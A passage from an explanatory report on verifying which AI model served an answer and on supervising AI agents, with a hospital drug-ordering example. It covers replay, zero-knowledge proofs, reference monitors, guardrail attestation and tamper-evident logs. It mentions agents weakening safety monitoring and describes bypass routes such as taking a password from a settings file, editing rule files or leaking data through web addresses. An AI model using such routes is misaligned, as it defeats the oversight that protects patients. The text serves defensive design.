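Even emulation on ordinary processors is practical at this scale. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. The estimate rises to at least ten times as many processors once the emulator's inefficiency is included. That many checks would have a 96% chance of detecting a host that falsified one answer in a thousand.

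Spot checks are much weaker against a single targeted change. If someone altered one answer in a million to harm a particular patient, 300 checks would have about a 0.03% chance of including it.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer who cannot get the seed or the host's logs can still check for a substitute model using only the text. *API-TAIL* looks for answers that are unusual for the advertised model at every plausible temperature, so that an honest host with an undocumented temperature setting does not set off the alarm. The paper tested this method on services that claimed to run one of two open models. In 13 of 16 cases where a host sent 10% of its traffic to another model, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few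 minutes on the auditor's own GPU.

Substituting a compressed copy of the same model is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested replacing a small 16-bit Qwen model with its 4-bit version and found that detection depended on the prompts and the model.

#### The Kimi K2 comparison

Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many companies began to host it. After users complained of uneven quality, Moonshot released a test that compares these hosts with its own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends each host a fixed set of conversations and checks when and how the model makes tool calls (requests to run another program, such as a database search). Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's service.

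Faults in the serving software can cause such a gap even when the provider has not substituted a cheaper model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Moonshot's genuine weights on vLLM. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, and the engineer's copy made 218. vLLM was omitting the marker for the start of the model's reply, garbling empty messages in the conversation history, and rejecting calls with slightly unusual labels because its parser was too strict. Fixes to the prompt format raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks these with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

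Token-by-token replay could have missed all this. If the verifier had started from the garbled prompt that reached the model, its trusted copy of the model would have matched every token. To catch such problems, the verifier has to start from the customer's original message and apply the approved formatting itself.

Moonshot AI later found that many of the odd scores came from hosts using the wrong sampling settings. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces six broader tests, including long mathematics problems that reveal quantization damage short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A host can use the results to repair its system, but a low score does not show whether the host was careless or dishonest.

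### Who can hold the trusted copy

Replay requires the weights. The hospital can check a host of an open model itself or hire any competent auditor to do it. If the model is private, somebody whom the developer trusts has to hold the copy, and the hospital has to trust that party's report. The regulator is a natural choice, since it has already tested the model, but it would then have to guard the weights against theft. The developer could run the replay itself, which would protect the hospital from a dishonest cloud company but not from a dishonest developer. (Cryptographic proofs aim to remove the need to share the weights at all.)

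A replay server is easier to protect than the main service. It does not have to be fast or constantly online, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that it could run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) or almost entirely cut off from other networks. But it needs the prompts as well as the answers. The hospital's prompts contain patient records, so the auditor would need permission to read them or would have to use invented cases that the cloud company could not distinguish from real ones.

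Speed-up methods also complicate the check. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay this process but did not test it. For the replay to work, the host would have to record how it chose each token.

Replay also usually happens after the doctor has read the answer. A host could hold each answer until it passes, but this would delay the answers and require replaying all of the host's traffic. Even then, the check would only confirm that the approved model produced the answer. If that model wrongly says an antibiotic is safe to take with warfarin, the trusted copy will make the same mistake, and the answer will still get the best possible score, 0.

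## Cryptographic proofs of a computation

Replay requires someone outside the cloud company to hold a copy of the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The company sends the hospital an answer and a proof file, and a program on an ordinary processor accepts the file only if the approved model produced that answer. The file reveals nothing else about the weights.

The method has four steps:

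1. The developer commits to the weights, and the regulator publishes the commitment for the version it approved.
2. The developer writes the model's computation as a long list of equations over a finite field. A simple example is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where results that reach p wrap around to 0, like the hours on a clock.
3. After answering a request, the cloud company proves that it knows weights that match the commitment, and intermediate values, that together satisfy every equation for this prompt and this answer.
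4. The hospital checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so rounding can't make two machines' results differ if both do the computation correctly. However, numbers wrap around at the prime p. If p were 7, then 3 × 5 would equal 1, and a dishonest prover could pass off 1 as the ordinary product. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every number so that no equation can hold merely because of wrapping.

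### Freivalds' check

The checksums for matrix multiplication are close to the idea behind these proofs. Comparing row sums amounts to multiplying both sides of AB = C by a column of ones, and an attacker who knows this can choose errors that cancel. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random column r and testing whether

A(Br) = Cr

Suppose the cloud company multiplies A by B and returns a false C, in which the second row should be 43 and 50:

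```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 44  49 |
```

The false row still adds up to 93, so a check of the row sums would pass. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, there are four possible checks:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | Fail |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | Fail |
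| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Pass |

This C passes with probability 1/2, and no wrong C has a higher chance of passing. Suppose C has an error in column j, and fix every entry of r except r_j. In the row with the error, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides of the equation, so at most one of the two values can make the sides equal. A wrong C therefore passes k independent checks with probability at most 2^−k, or about one in a million for k = 20.

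For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes 69 billion. But the verifier needs A, B and C, and the hospital has neither the weights nor the activations.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets the hospital check a long sum without seeing its terms. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum. In the example, the correct bottom-right entry of C is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

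The company first turns each list of numbers into a polynomial. The function a(x) = 3 + x equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and b(x) = 6 + 2x equals 6 and 8 at the same points. The company claims that a(0)b(0) + a(1)b(1) = 50, and the two sides proceed as follows:

1. The company sends the polynomial g(x) = a(x)b(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x².
2. The hospital checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The hospital picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 128.
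4. The company reveals a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, and proves that these values agree with its commitments. Their product is 128, so the hospital accepts.

If the company claimed 58, it would have to send a false polynomial, such as 22 + 12x + 2x². This passes step 2 but gives 132 at x = 5, where the commitments give 128. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so if the point is chosen at random from 2.1 billion, the company would avoid detection less than once in a billion attempts.

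A sum of 4,096 terms needs 12 variables, because 2^12 = 4,096, and 12 rounds. In each round the company sends a polynomial in one variable, and the hospital fixes that variable at a random value, which halves the number of terms left. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives the limit on successful cheating over v rounds as

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_v) / |F|

where d_j is the degree of the polynomial in round j and |F| is the number of elements in the field. Solberg draws the random values for these rounds from an extended field with about 2^124 elements, which makes the chance negligible.

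To check a whole model, the verifier starts from a claim about the output layer and uses sum-check to reduce it to a claim about the layer before. It repeats this step back to the prompt, which the hospital knows. It checks claims about weights against the commitment. In practice, the company derives each random number by hashing the messages it has already fixed, so the hospital does not have to take part and anyone can check the finished proof later.

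Revealing values such as a(5) leaks a little information about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system hides those values with random masks. Solberg's system does not use masks yet, so a client who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct every weight. For now, it suits only models whose weights are already public.

### Why softmax costs more

Softmax turns scores into probabilities using exponentials, which have no short polynomial formula. The usual solution is a table of every permitted input and its output. The company commits to the table and proves that each input-output pair it used appears there (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

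Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, but proving the result with sum-check takes only about n². Nonlinear functions don't have this saving, because every value needs at least one lookup. Most rounding does too. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights contains 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token. Attention needs an exponential for each pair of tokens, so long inputs take especially long to prove. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 57% longer to prove than four sequences of 4,096.

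Lookups are only part of the computation that proving requires. When Xia and colleagues measured six provers, the most demanding stage varied with the system and the input length. Proving also makes little use of the low-precision circuits that make AI chips fast. The record of intermediate values can also be too large for the GPU's memory.

### Speed and size in 2026

Proving has become much faster in two years. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model. In 2025, ZKTorch, a more general system, built proofs from standard blocks and merged them, but the version Xia and colleagues measured ran only on CPUs. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it uses a newer GPU and does not hide the weights.

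On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a one-time commitment that takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. On the same model, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number of tokens when it proves requests in batches.

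| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Verification on a CPU | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 20.2 s | 106.2 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 17–21 s | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
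| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s for samples from one answer | 10.8 s | 8 MiB | Intended, security proof incomplete |

The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, but has not published its code.

With these systems, proving an answer still takes far more computing power than generating it. FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, and Solberg's system needs about 90 times that of a fast 8-bit server. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A doctor would normally read the answer minutes before the proof was ready.

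By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but neither setting proves that the reply is complete. If the model wrote "safe with warfarin if you halve the dose", a company could cut the sentence after "warfarin" and the shorter reply would still pass. Solberg's proofs would expose the cut because they cover the stopping rule.

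### The proved model and the served model

Commercial services run models in floating-point arithmetic, while most proofs cover a version that uses integers. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the integer version scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%.

One solution is to serve the integer version, as Solberg's software does. The proof then covers exactly the computation that produced the answer, but the regulator has to test and approve that version. Using more precise numbers in the attention calculation would close about 37% of the gap in how well the two versions predict text. Solberg estimates that this would make proving 30% slower for 4,096 tokens and 68% slower for 16,384.

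The company could instead serve the floating-point model and check the stored reply against the integer one. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that this failed for FlashProve under the strict rule, because none of 192 floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is unsurprising, since FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of Wikipedia text. At that rate, if the disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. A looser rule lets genuine replies pass, but passing no longer shows how the company generated the text.

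*FlashProve-Next* tries to prove the floating-point run itself. The server records the numbers that enter and leave each block of the computation, and the prover checks that a random sample of blocks is correct to within a rounding tolerance. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors do not build up from layer to layer. In calibration on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks fell outside the tolerance.

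This approach gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The method is therefore suited to catching a company that saves money by using a cheaper model, but it would probably miss one that changed a single word, such as "avoid" to "safe".

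### Whom the hospital has to trust

| | Attestation with a TEE | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trust assumption | The chip maker is honest, and nobody has broken the hardware or stolen a signing key | The auditor is honest and has the right weights | The cryptography is sound, and the verification program is correct |
| Who needs the weights | The protected machine | The host and the auditor | The company that makes the proof |
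| What the evidence covers | The software that the machine loaded | The answers that the auditor checked | The answers, or parts of answers, with a proof |
| Extra computation | From almost nothing to more than half | One pass through the model per checked answer | Tens of times the original computation |

With a proof, the hospital no longer has to trust the chip maker or the auditor, but it still needs the right commitment. Solberg warns that the server must never supply it, because a dishonest host would commit to its own model. The hospital must also convert its prompt into tokens itself and see any system prompt that the company adds. If the company adds hidden instructions, the proof covers a different request from the one the hospital made. *FlashProve-Next* keeps such instructions secret but commits to them in advance, so the company cannot change them without changing the commitment.

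Verification programs can have bugs too. FlashProve has a security proof for its protocol and a slow reference verifier, both written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The faster C++ verifier has no such proof, though it agreed with the reference on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

The cryptographic assumptions also differ between systems. zkLLM relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Sable and FlashProve use hash-based commitments, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe against quantum computers.

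### Proving only part of the work

As with replay, the hospital can save money by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. At Solberg's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19. The company must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the hospital picks.

A TEE could cover the remaining answers. Every answer would come with an attestation report, and the sampled proofs would discourage a host with a stolen attestation key from swapping the model. A TEE could also split the work of a single answer with an ordinary GPU. The TEE would calculate softmax and the other nonlinear functions, send the matrix multiplications to the GPU, and test the results with Freivalds' check. The hospital would then have to trust the TEE but not the GPU.

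Other schemes sample parts of the computation without using a TEE. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with openings of randomly chosen parts of a committed computation. Committing to the whole record took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove inference on Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify it. But one opening covers only a small part of the computation and reveals the weights it uses, so this kind of check suits repeated audits better than certifying one critical answer.

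*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer and links the layers with hashes. When proving every layer is impractical, the conference version, *NANOZK*, selects layers by a statistical measure of importance. A company that could predict the selection could cheat in the other layers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the paper's warning that full soundness requires checking every layer. It also notes that the time for a full block at the width of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is a projection.

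### Proofs of training

A developer can also prove that it trained a model in a stated way. The proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the update to the weights. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step takes to run. It handles only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Even with this restriction, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four weeks.

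In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor chooses some examples, and the developer proves that the finished model reaches a claimed training objective on them, rather than proving every step of training. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-weight model, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds for 512 tokens, calculated by adding up benchmarks of separate operations. The proof is evidence about the result of training, but it cannot rule out that the developer also trained the model on something else.

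### Unsafe models and unreported work

A valid proof, like a matching hash, does not rule out a backdoor that the developer planted before the regulator approved the model. A proof that training used a particular dataset has the same weakness, because the dataset may contain the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. A developer can also prove a model's score on a test, but the proof does not show how informative the test is.

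A proof also covers only the computation the company chose to prove. When the software draws tokens at random, the company could refuse requests until the random seed produced an answer it liked, and then prove that answer. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. The company could also feed the same patient records to a second, unapproved model without telling the hospital. The proofs the hospital received would still be valid, because they don't cover the company's other computations.

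## Supervisory software and tamper-evident records

Suppose the hospital lets the approved model work as an agent that reads patient records, looks up drug interactions and sends orders to the pharmacy. It makes tool calls, and a program around the model, called the harness, carries them out. Replay or a cryptographic proof could later confirm that the approved model wrote an order for warfarin, but by then the pharmacy may have filled it. To stop a forbidden order, other software has to check each request before it takes effect.

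Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described such a component for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a person or program to use protected data, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The system always invokes it, so no request can go around it.
- Nobody it supervises can alter it.
- It is small enough for people to check thoroughly.

The hospital might let the agent draft orders but allow only a doctor to approve them. If the agent can open a command line and find the pharmacy database's password in a settings file, it can approve an order without invoking the monitor. If the agent can edit the file that contains the rules, the monitor is not protected from alteration. Size is a less obvious problem. A monitor that has to understand every tool and document format may grow to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a bug in any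 of them could let a forbidden order through.

### Where to put the monitor

The easiest place to put a check is inside the agent's harness, where a few lines of code can refuse any drug dose above a limit. This code has all the context it needs, including the patient, the drug and the conversation so far. But it runs in the same process as software that the agent can influence. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* calls the harness a poor place for a security guarantee, because developers design harnesses to be modified. Tampering with oversight is a practical concern, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

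A monitor can also run beneath the agent, in the hypervisor. An agent that takes over the operating system of its own virtual machine still does not control the hypervisor. But a hypervisor handles blocks of memory and network packets, and it is hard to tell from those whether an order is for 5 mg or 50 mg. The hospital could solve this by putting a small gateway program in a second virtual machine. The hypervisor would send all outgoing traffic from the agent's virtual machine through the gateway, which would read each request and apply the rules.

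This arrangement requires the hospital to trust the hypervisor, even though attestation was meant to remove that need. Protecting the agent from the cloud company partly conflicts with monitoring it. If the agent runs in a protected virtual machine, the encryption that keeps the cloud company out also stops a monitor in the hypervisor from reading the agent's memory. The gateway still works, because requests have to leave the virtual machine to have any effect.

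The monitor can instead run on a separate processor, such as the data processing unit (DPU) that handles a server's network traffic. A DPU has its own memory and operating system, so it can keep working after an agent has taken over the whole server. But it can check only the traffic that passes through it, and it needs the keys to read encrypted traffic.

### NVIDIA's agent safety platform

The Open Agent Safety Platform (NVIDIA, 2026), released on September 28, combines two of these positions. The open-source program OpenShell runs on the server's main processor, and the monitor Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 DPU.

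NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a sandbox that restricts which files and networks an agent can use. The restrictions also apply to any program that the agent writes and starts. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. It can let the agent read a patient's record but block changes to it, even if both requests use the same interface. The agent never holds the real password for the record system, because the supervisor adds it after approving the request. A gateway manages the policies for many sandboxes.

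The fourth part, the policy prover, checks the policies themselves. The hospital might set a limit such as "no agent can approve an order". When someone proposes a new policy, the prover uses formal logic to prove that the policy stays within the limit or to find an action that would violate it. People can still make the final decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes a link to the messaging service Slack that lets users approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions.

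NVIDIA tested OpenShell against agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository, in twelve sessions totaling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An agent that can keep asking needs only one wrong approval, so the test supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer. However, a single rejected policy is little evidence of how OpenShell would perform against other attacks.

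The prover also covers only the permissions that somebody has modelled. For example, if a policy lets the agent read public web pages, the agent could leak a patient's name by putting it in the address of a page it requests. NVIDIA lists such side effects, in which a permitted interface moves data outside the intended controls, among the common gaps in agent systems.

#### A monitor on its own chip

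In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD server design, the DPU sits on the only path between the agent's machine and its model. If Sentry blocks that path, the agent cannot decide on its next step, although a program it has already started might keep running. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry is part of a reference design and needs supported hardware, so most existing servers cannot use it.

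Some traffic never reaches the DPU. WWT, a company that installs such systems, points out that data moving between GPUs over NVLink bypasses it. Traffic on the InfiniBand network that some large training jobs use also bypasses it, though monitoring software still collects metadata about that traffic. This probably matters little for an agent that orders drugs over an ordinary network, but it would matter more for a developer who wanted to supervise a training run.

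Even where Sentry receives all the traffic, someone has to define what counts as a violation. The German technology site Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether the system can reliably recognise every unwanted action, because that depends on the operator's policies and on how well the monitoring identifies bad behaviour.

The DPU can also be attacked, as Eclypsium showed with the earlier BlueField 3, and the cloud company normally controls it. Sentry could still protect the hospital from a misbehaving agent, but it would be weak evidence that the host is honest unless the hospital could verify the DPU's software.

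Designers also have to decide what happens when a monitor fails. In a hospital, blocking every request could delay an urgent drug. NVIDIA recommends that a missing or outdated control trigger a safer state that people approved in advance, and adds that critical systems may need to continue in a controlled way instead of stopping abruptly. For the hospital, that could mean doctors go back to entering orders themselves.

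### Proving that the isolation software works

A gateway in a second virtual machine is useful only if the hypervisor isolates the two machines from each other. Testing can check many cases but not all. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible state and input in a mathematical model of the software, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes two properties that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has proved about the software that separates its virtual machines. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine cannot change another's private data. If P_B(s) is the private data of machine B when the whole system is in state s, and an operation on a different machine moves the system to state s′, then

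P_B(s′) = P_B(s)

Confidentiality compares two possible states of the system. Write s ~ t if an outside observer cannot tell states s and t apart. If the same operation moves s to s′ and t to t′, then

s ~ t implies s′ ~ t′

For example, states s and t might differ only in whether the agent's private memory lists a penicillin allergy. If the observer cannot tell them apart now, no later operation will reveal the difference. AWS's version makes an exception for information that a virtual machine has permission to release.

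#### seL4

The best-known verified system of this kind is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can isolate programs or whole virtual machines from one another. Its central proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. In some configurations, further proofs extend this result to the machine code the processor runs and show that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality.

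The project has found no functional errors in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. It has found errors in code that the proofs do not cover, including multicore versions and support for Intel virtualisation features. Even in verified configurations, small defects have appeared in every category of unproved code and assumption.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists places where faults may remain, among them hand-written assembly code, start-up code and the handling of caches. The proof also assumes that the hardware works, an assumption that Rowhammer breaks. Timing is another gap. One program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how long a memory access takes, and some processors offer no way to close all such channels.

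The proofs also depend on the configuration. If an engineer gives the agent write access to the gateway's memory, seL4 will correctly allow those writes, and the gateway will have no protection.

#### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Commercial hypervisors are too large to verify in full. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, split a widely used hypervisor into a small core and a set of untrusted services. This let them prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core.

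AWS has built a similar commercial product. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, one small component controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. The component is available on all servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Graviton5 is an ordinary processor, not an AI chip, but an agent's harness and tools usually run on ordinary processors.

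The proof had about 260,000 lines of models and arguments in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in 2026. It covers the core operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine. It does not yet cover interrupt handling for virtual machines or the management of PCI devices. Accelerators are usually attached as PCI devices. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas seL4's machine-code proofs remove the need to trust the compiler on supported processors.

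AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, the hospital has to rely on AWS's description of what the proofs cover. It also needs evidence that its server is running the verified version, which attestation is meant to provide.

Neither system's proofs cover whether the agent's permissions are sensible. If the hospital lets the agent order warfarin, the agent can order the wrong dose even when a verified hypervisor isolates it correctly.

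### Proof that a guardrail ran

The hospital might buy its agent from a small developer who promises that every answer passes through a guardrail, software that screens a model's inputs, outputs or actions against stated rules. The hospital cannot see whether this happens, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's instructions. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to check the promise without exposing the agent:

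1. The developer puts the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which records the wrapper's measurement.
2. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not include the agent, which stays secret.
3. The hospital sends a request x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its output and tool calls, and returns a response r.
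4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs a document that contains d and the measurement.
5. The hospital checks the signature, compares the measurement with one it calculated from the public source code, and hashes x and r itself.

The measurement changes if the developer removes the guardrail, and the hash no longer matches if they edit the response afterwards. When the team simulated tampering, verification caught all 10 attempts with changed guardrail code, all 100 with a changed response and all 100 with random bytes of the signed document altered. These tests confirm that the implementation follows the design, but the team did not attack the TEE or try to fool the guardrail in any of them.

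The team built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web. Running in the TEE made each step 25% to 38% slower on average:

| Step | Ordinary server | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
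| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Signing took another tenth of a second, and a user could verify the result in about 5 milliseconds. The overhead would bother the hospital less than the 16 seconds Loki takes without a TEE. The server's cost rose more steeply, from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, mainly because the whole guardrail system had to fit in the TEE's memory.

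#### What the signature leaves out

The experiment used AWS's Nitro Enclaves, so anyone who checks the proof has to trust AWS to measure the code honestly and protect the signing keys. The experiment also called its AI models through outside services, including the Llama Guard model that judged safety. The signed document shows that the approved wrapper sent text to a particular service, but not which model that service used, so the hospital would still face the substitution problem that audits have found among resellers.

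The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and 41% of the examples it flagged as unsafe were safe. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples but also rejected 39% of the factual ones. A false statement about warfarin that Loki missed would still come with a valid proof.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful answer until it passes. The agent and the wrapper also share one TEE, so if a bug in the wrapper let the agent run commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts that cannot run as programs. This would protect the guardrail better, but it would exclude agents that depend on their own private code.

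The paper warns developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The proof is still useful against a developer who skips the guardrail to save time or money, which may be more common than a deliberate attack. The hospital would need separate evidence that the guardrail works on medical questions.

### Hash-chained logs

If an agent's order harms a patient, investigators will want to know what the agent did and which checks ran. An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry, much as a measured boot builds up its register:

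hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ || entryₙ)

A log of three events might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent reads the record of patient 17 | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 09:01 Interaction check returns a warning | 5c1e | a907 |
| 3 | 09:02 Agent sends an order for warfarin | a907 | 3fd2 |

After an accident, an employee changes entry 2 to "Interaction check returns no warning". The entry now hashes to 71b8, but entry 3 still contains a907, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

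A more careful employee would also put 71b8 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which might become c640. The altered chain would then be consistent, and only somebody who had saved the original final hash, 3fd2, could tell that the log had changed. The same is true if the employee deletes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

A log's owner has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals so that any later rewriting can be detected. If a cloud company does this every ten minutes, it can still rewrite up to ten minutes of events before it sends the next hash. It could also keep two logs and show one to a hospital and the other to a regulator, but the hospital and regulator would discover this if they compared hashes. The outsider needs only the hash, so it does not have to read any patient records.

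Digital signatures add evidence of who wrote each entry, but a company that holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten entry. Sokolov compares a signed log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. He proposes that each log entry refer to a recent hardware report on the machine that wrote it. Investigators could then find cases where the log records an authorised action but the hardware report shows modified software.

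### The TRACE specification

A hospital that uses AI agents from several vendors would have trouble checking their records if each vendor used a different format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a common format. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the project.

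A TRACE record links information about the environment in which the agent ran, the software, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data, and the tools the agent used. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it builds on existing internet standards. One sets the format of the signed claims, and another defines the roles of the machine that produces evidence, the party that checks it, and the party that relies on the result. A draft standard covers recording the evidence in a transparency ledger, which can serve as the outside party that holds the hashes.

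For the warfarin order, a record could show that the approved agent software ran in a protected virtual machine, under version 12 of the hospital's prescribing policy, with access to the pharmacy tool. The hospital could give the record to a regulator, who could check it without relying on what the cloud company says.

OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force while an agent ran. That is fair, but TRACE depends on the hardware beneath it. It uses AMD's SEV, so a host that can forge AMD attestation reports on an unpatched machine could presumably produce a false TRACE record. Developers downloaded the TRACE software library almost 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, which suggests interest but does not show how many organisations use it in live systems.

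### Complete and true records

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The second claim goes further than a signed record can support. A hash chain or a signature can reveal that somebody changed an entry after it was written, but the log may still omit important events or describe them wrongly.

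If a faulty harness writes "Interaction check returns no warning" without running the check, the chain will preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. Every hash will also match if the agent finds the pharmacy's password and places an order from a command line, even though the log will have no entry for the order.

The log's completeness depends on the reference monitor. If every order has to pass through one gateway, and the gateway writes an entry before it forwards the order, then no order can reach the pharmacy without leaving a record. Writing the entry afterwards would be riskier, because a crash between the two steps could leave a forwarded order unrecorded. The smaller drawback of writing it first is that the log may list orders that never arrived, so the gateway should add a second entry when the pharmacy responds.

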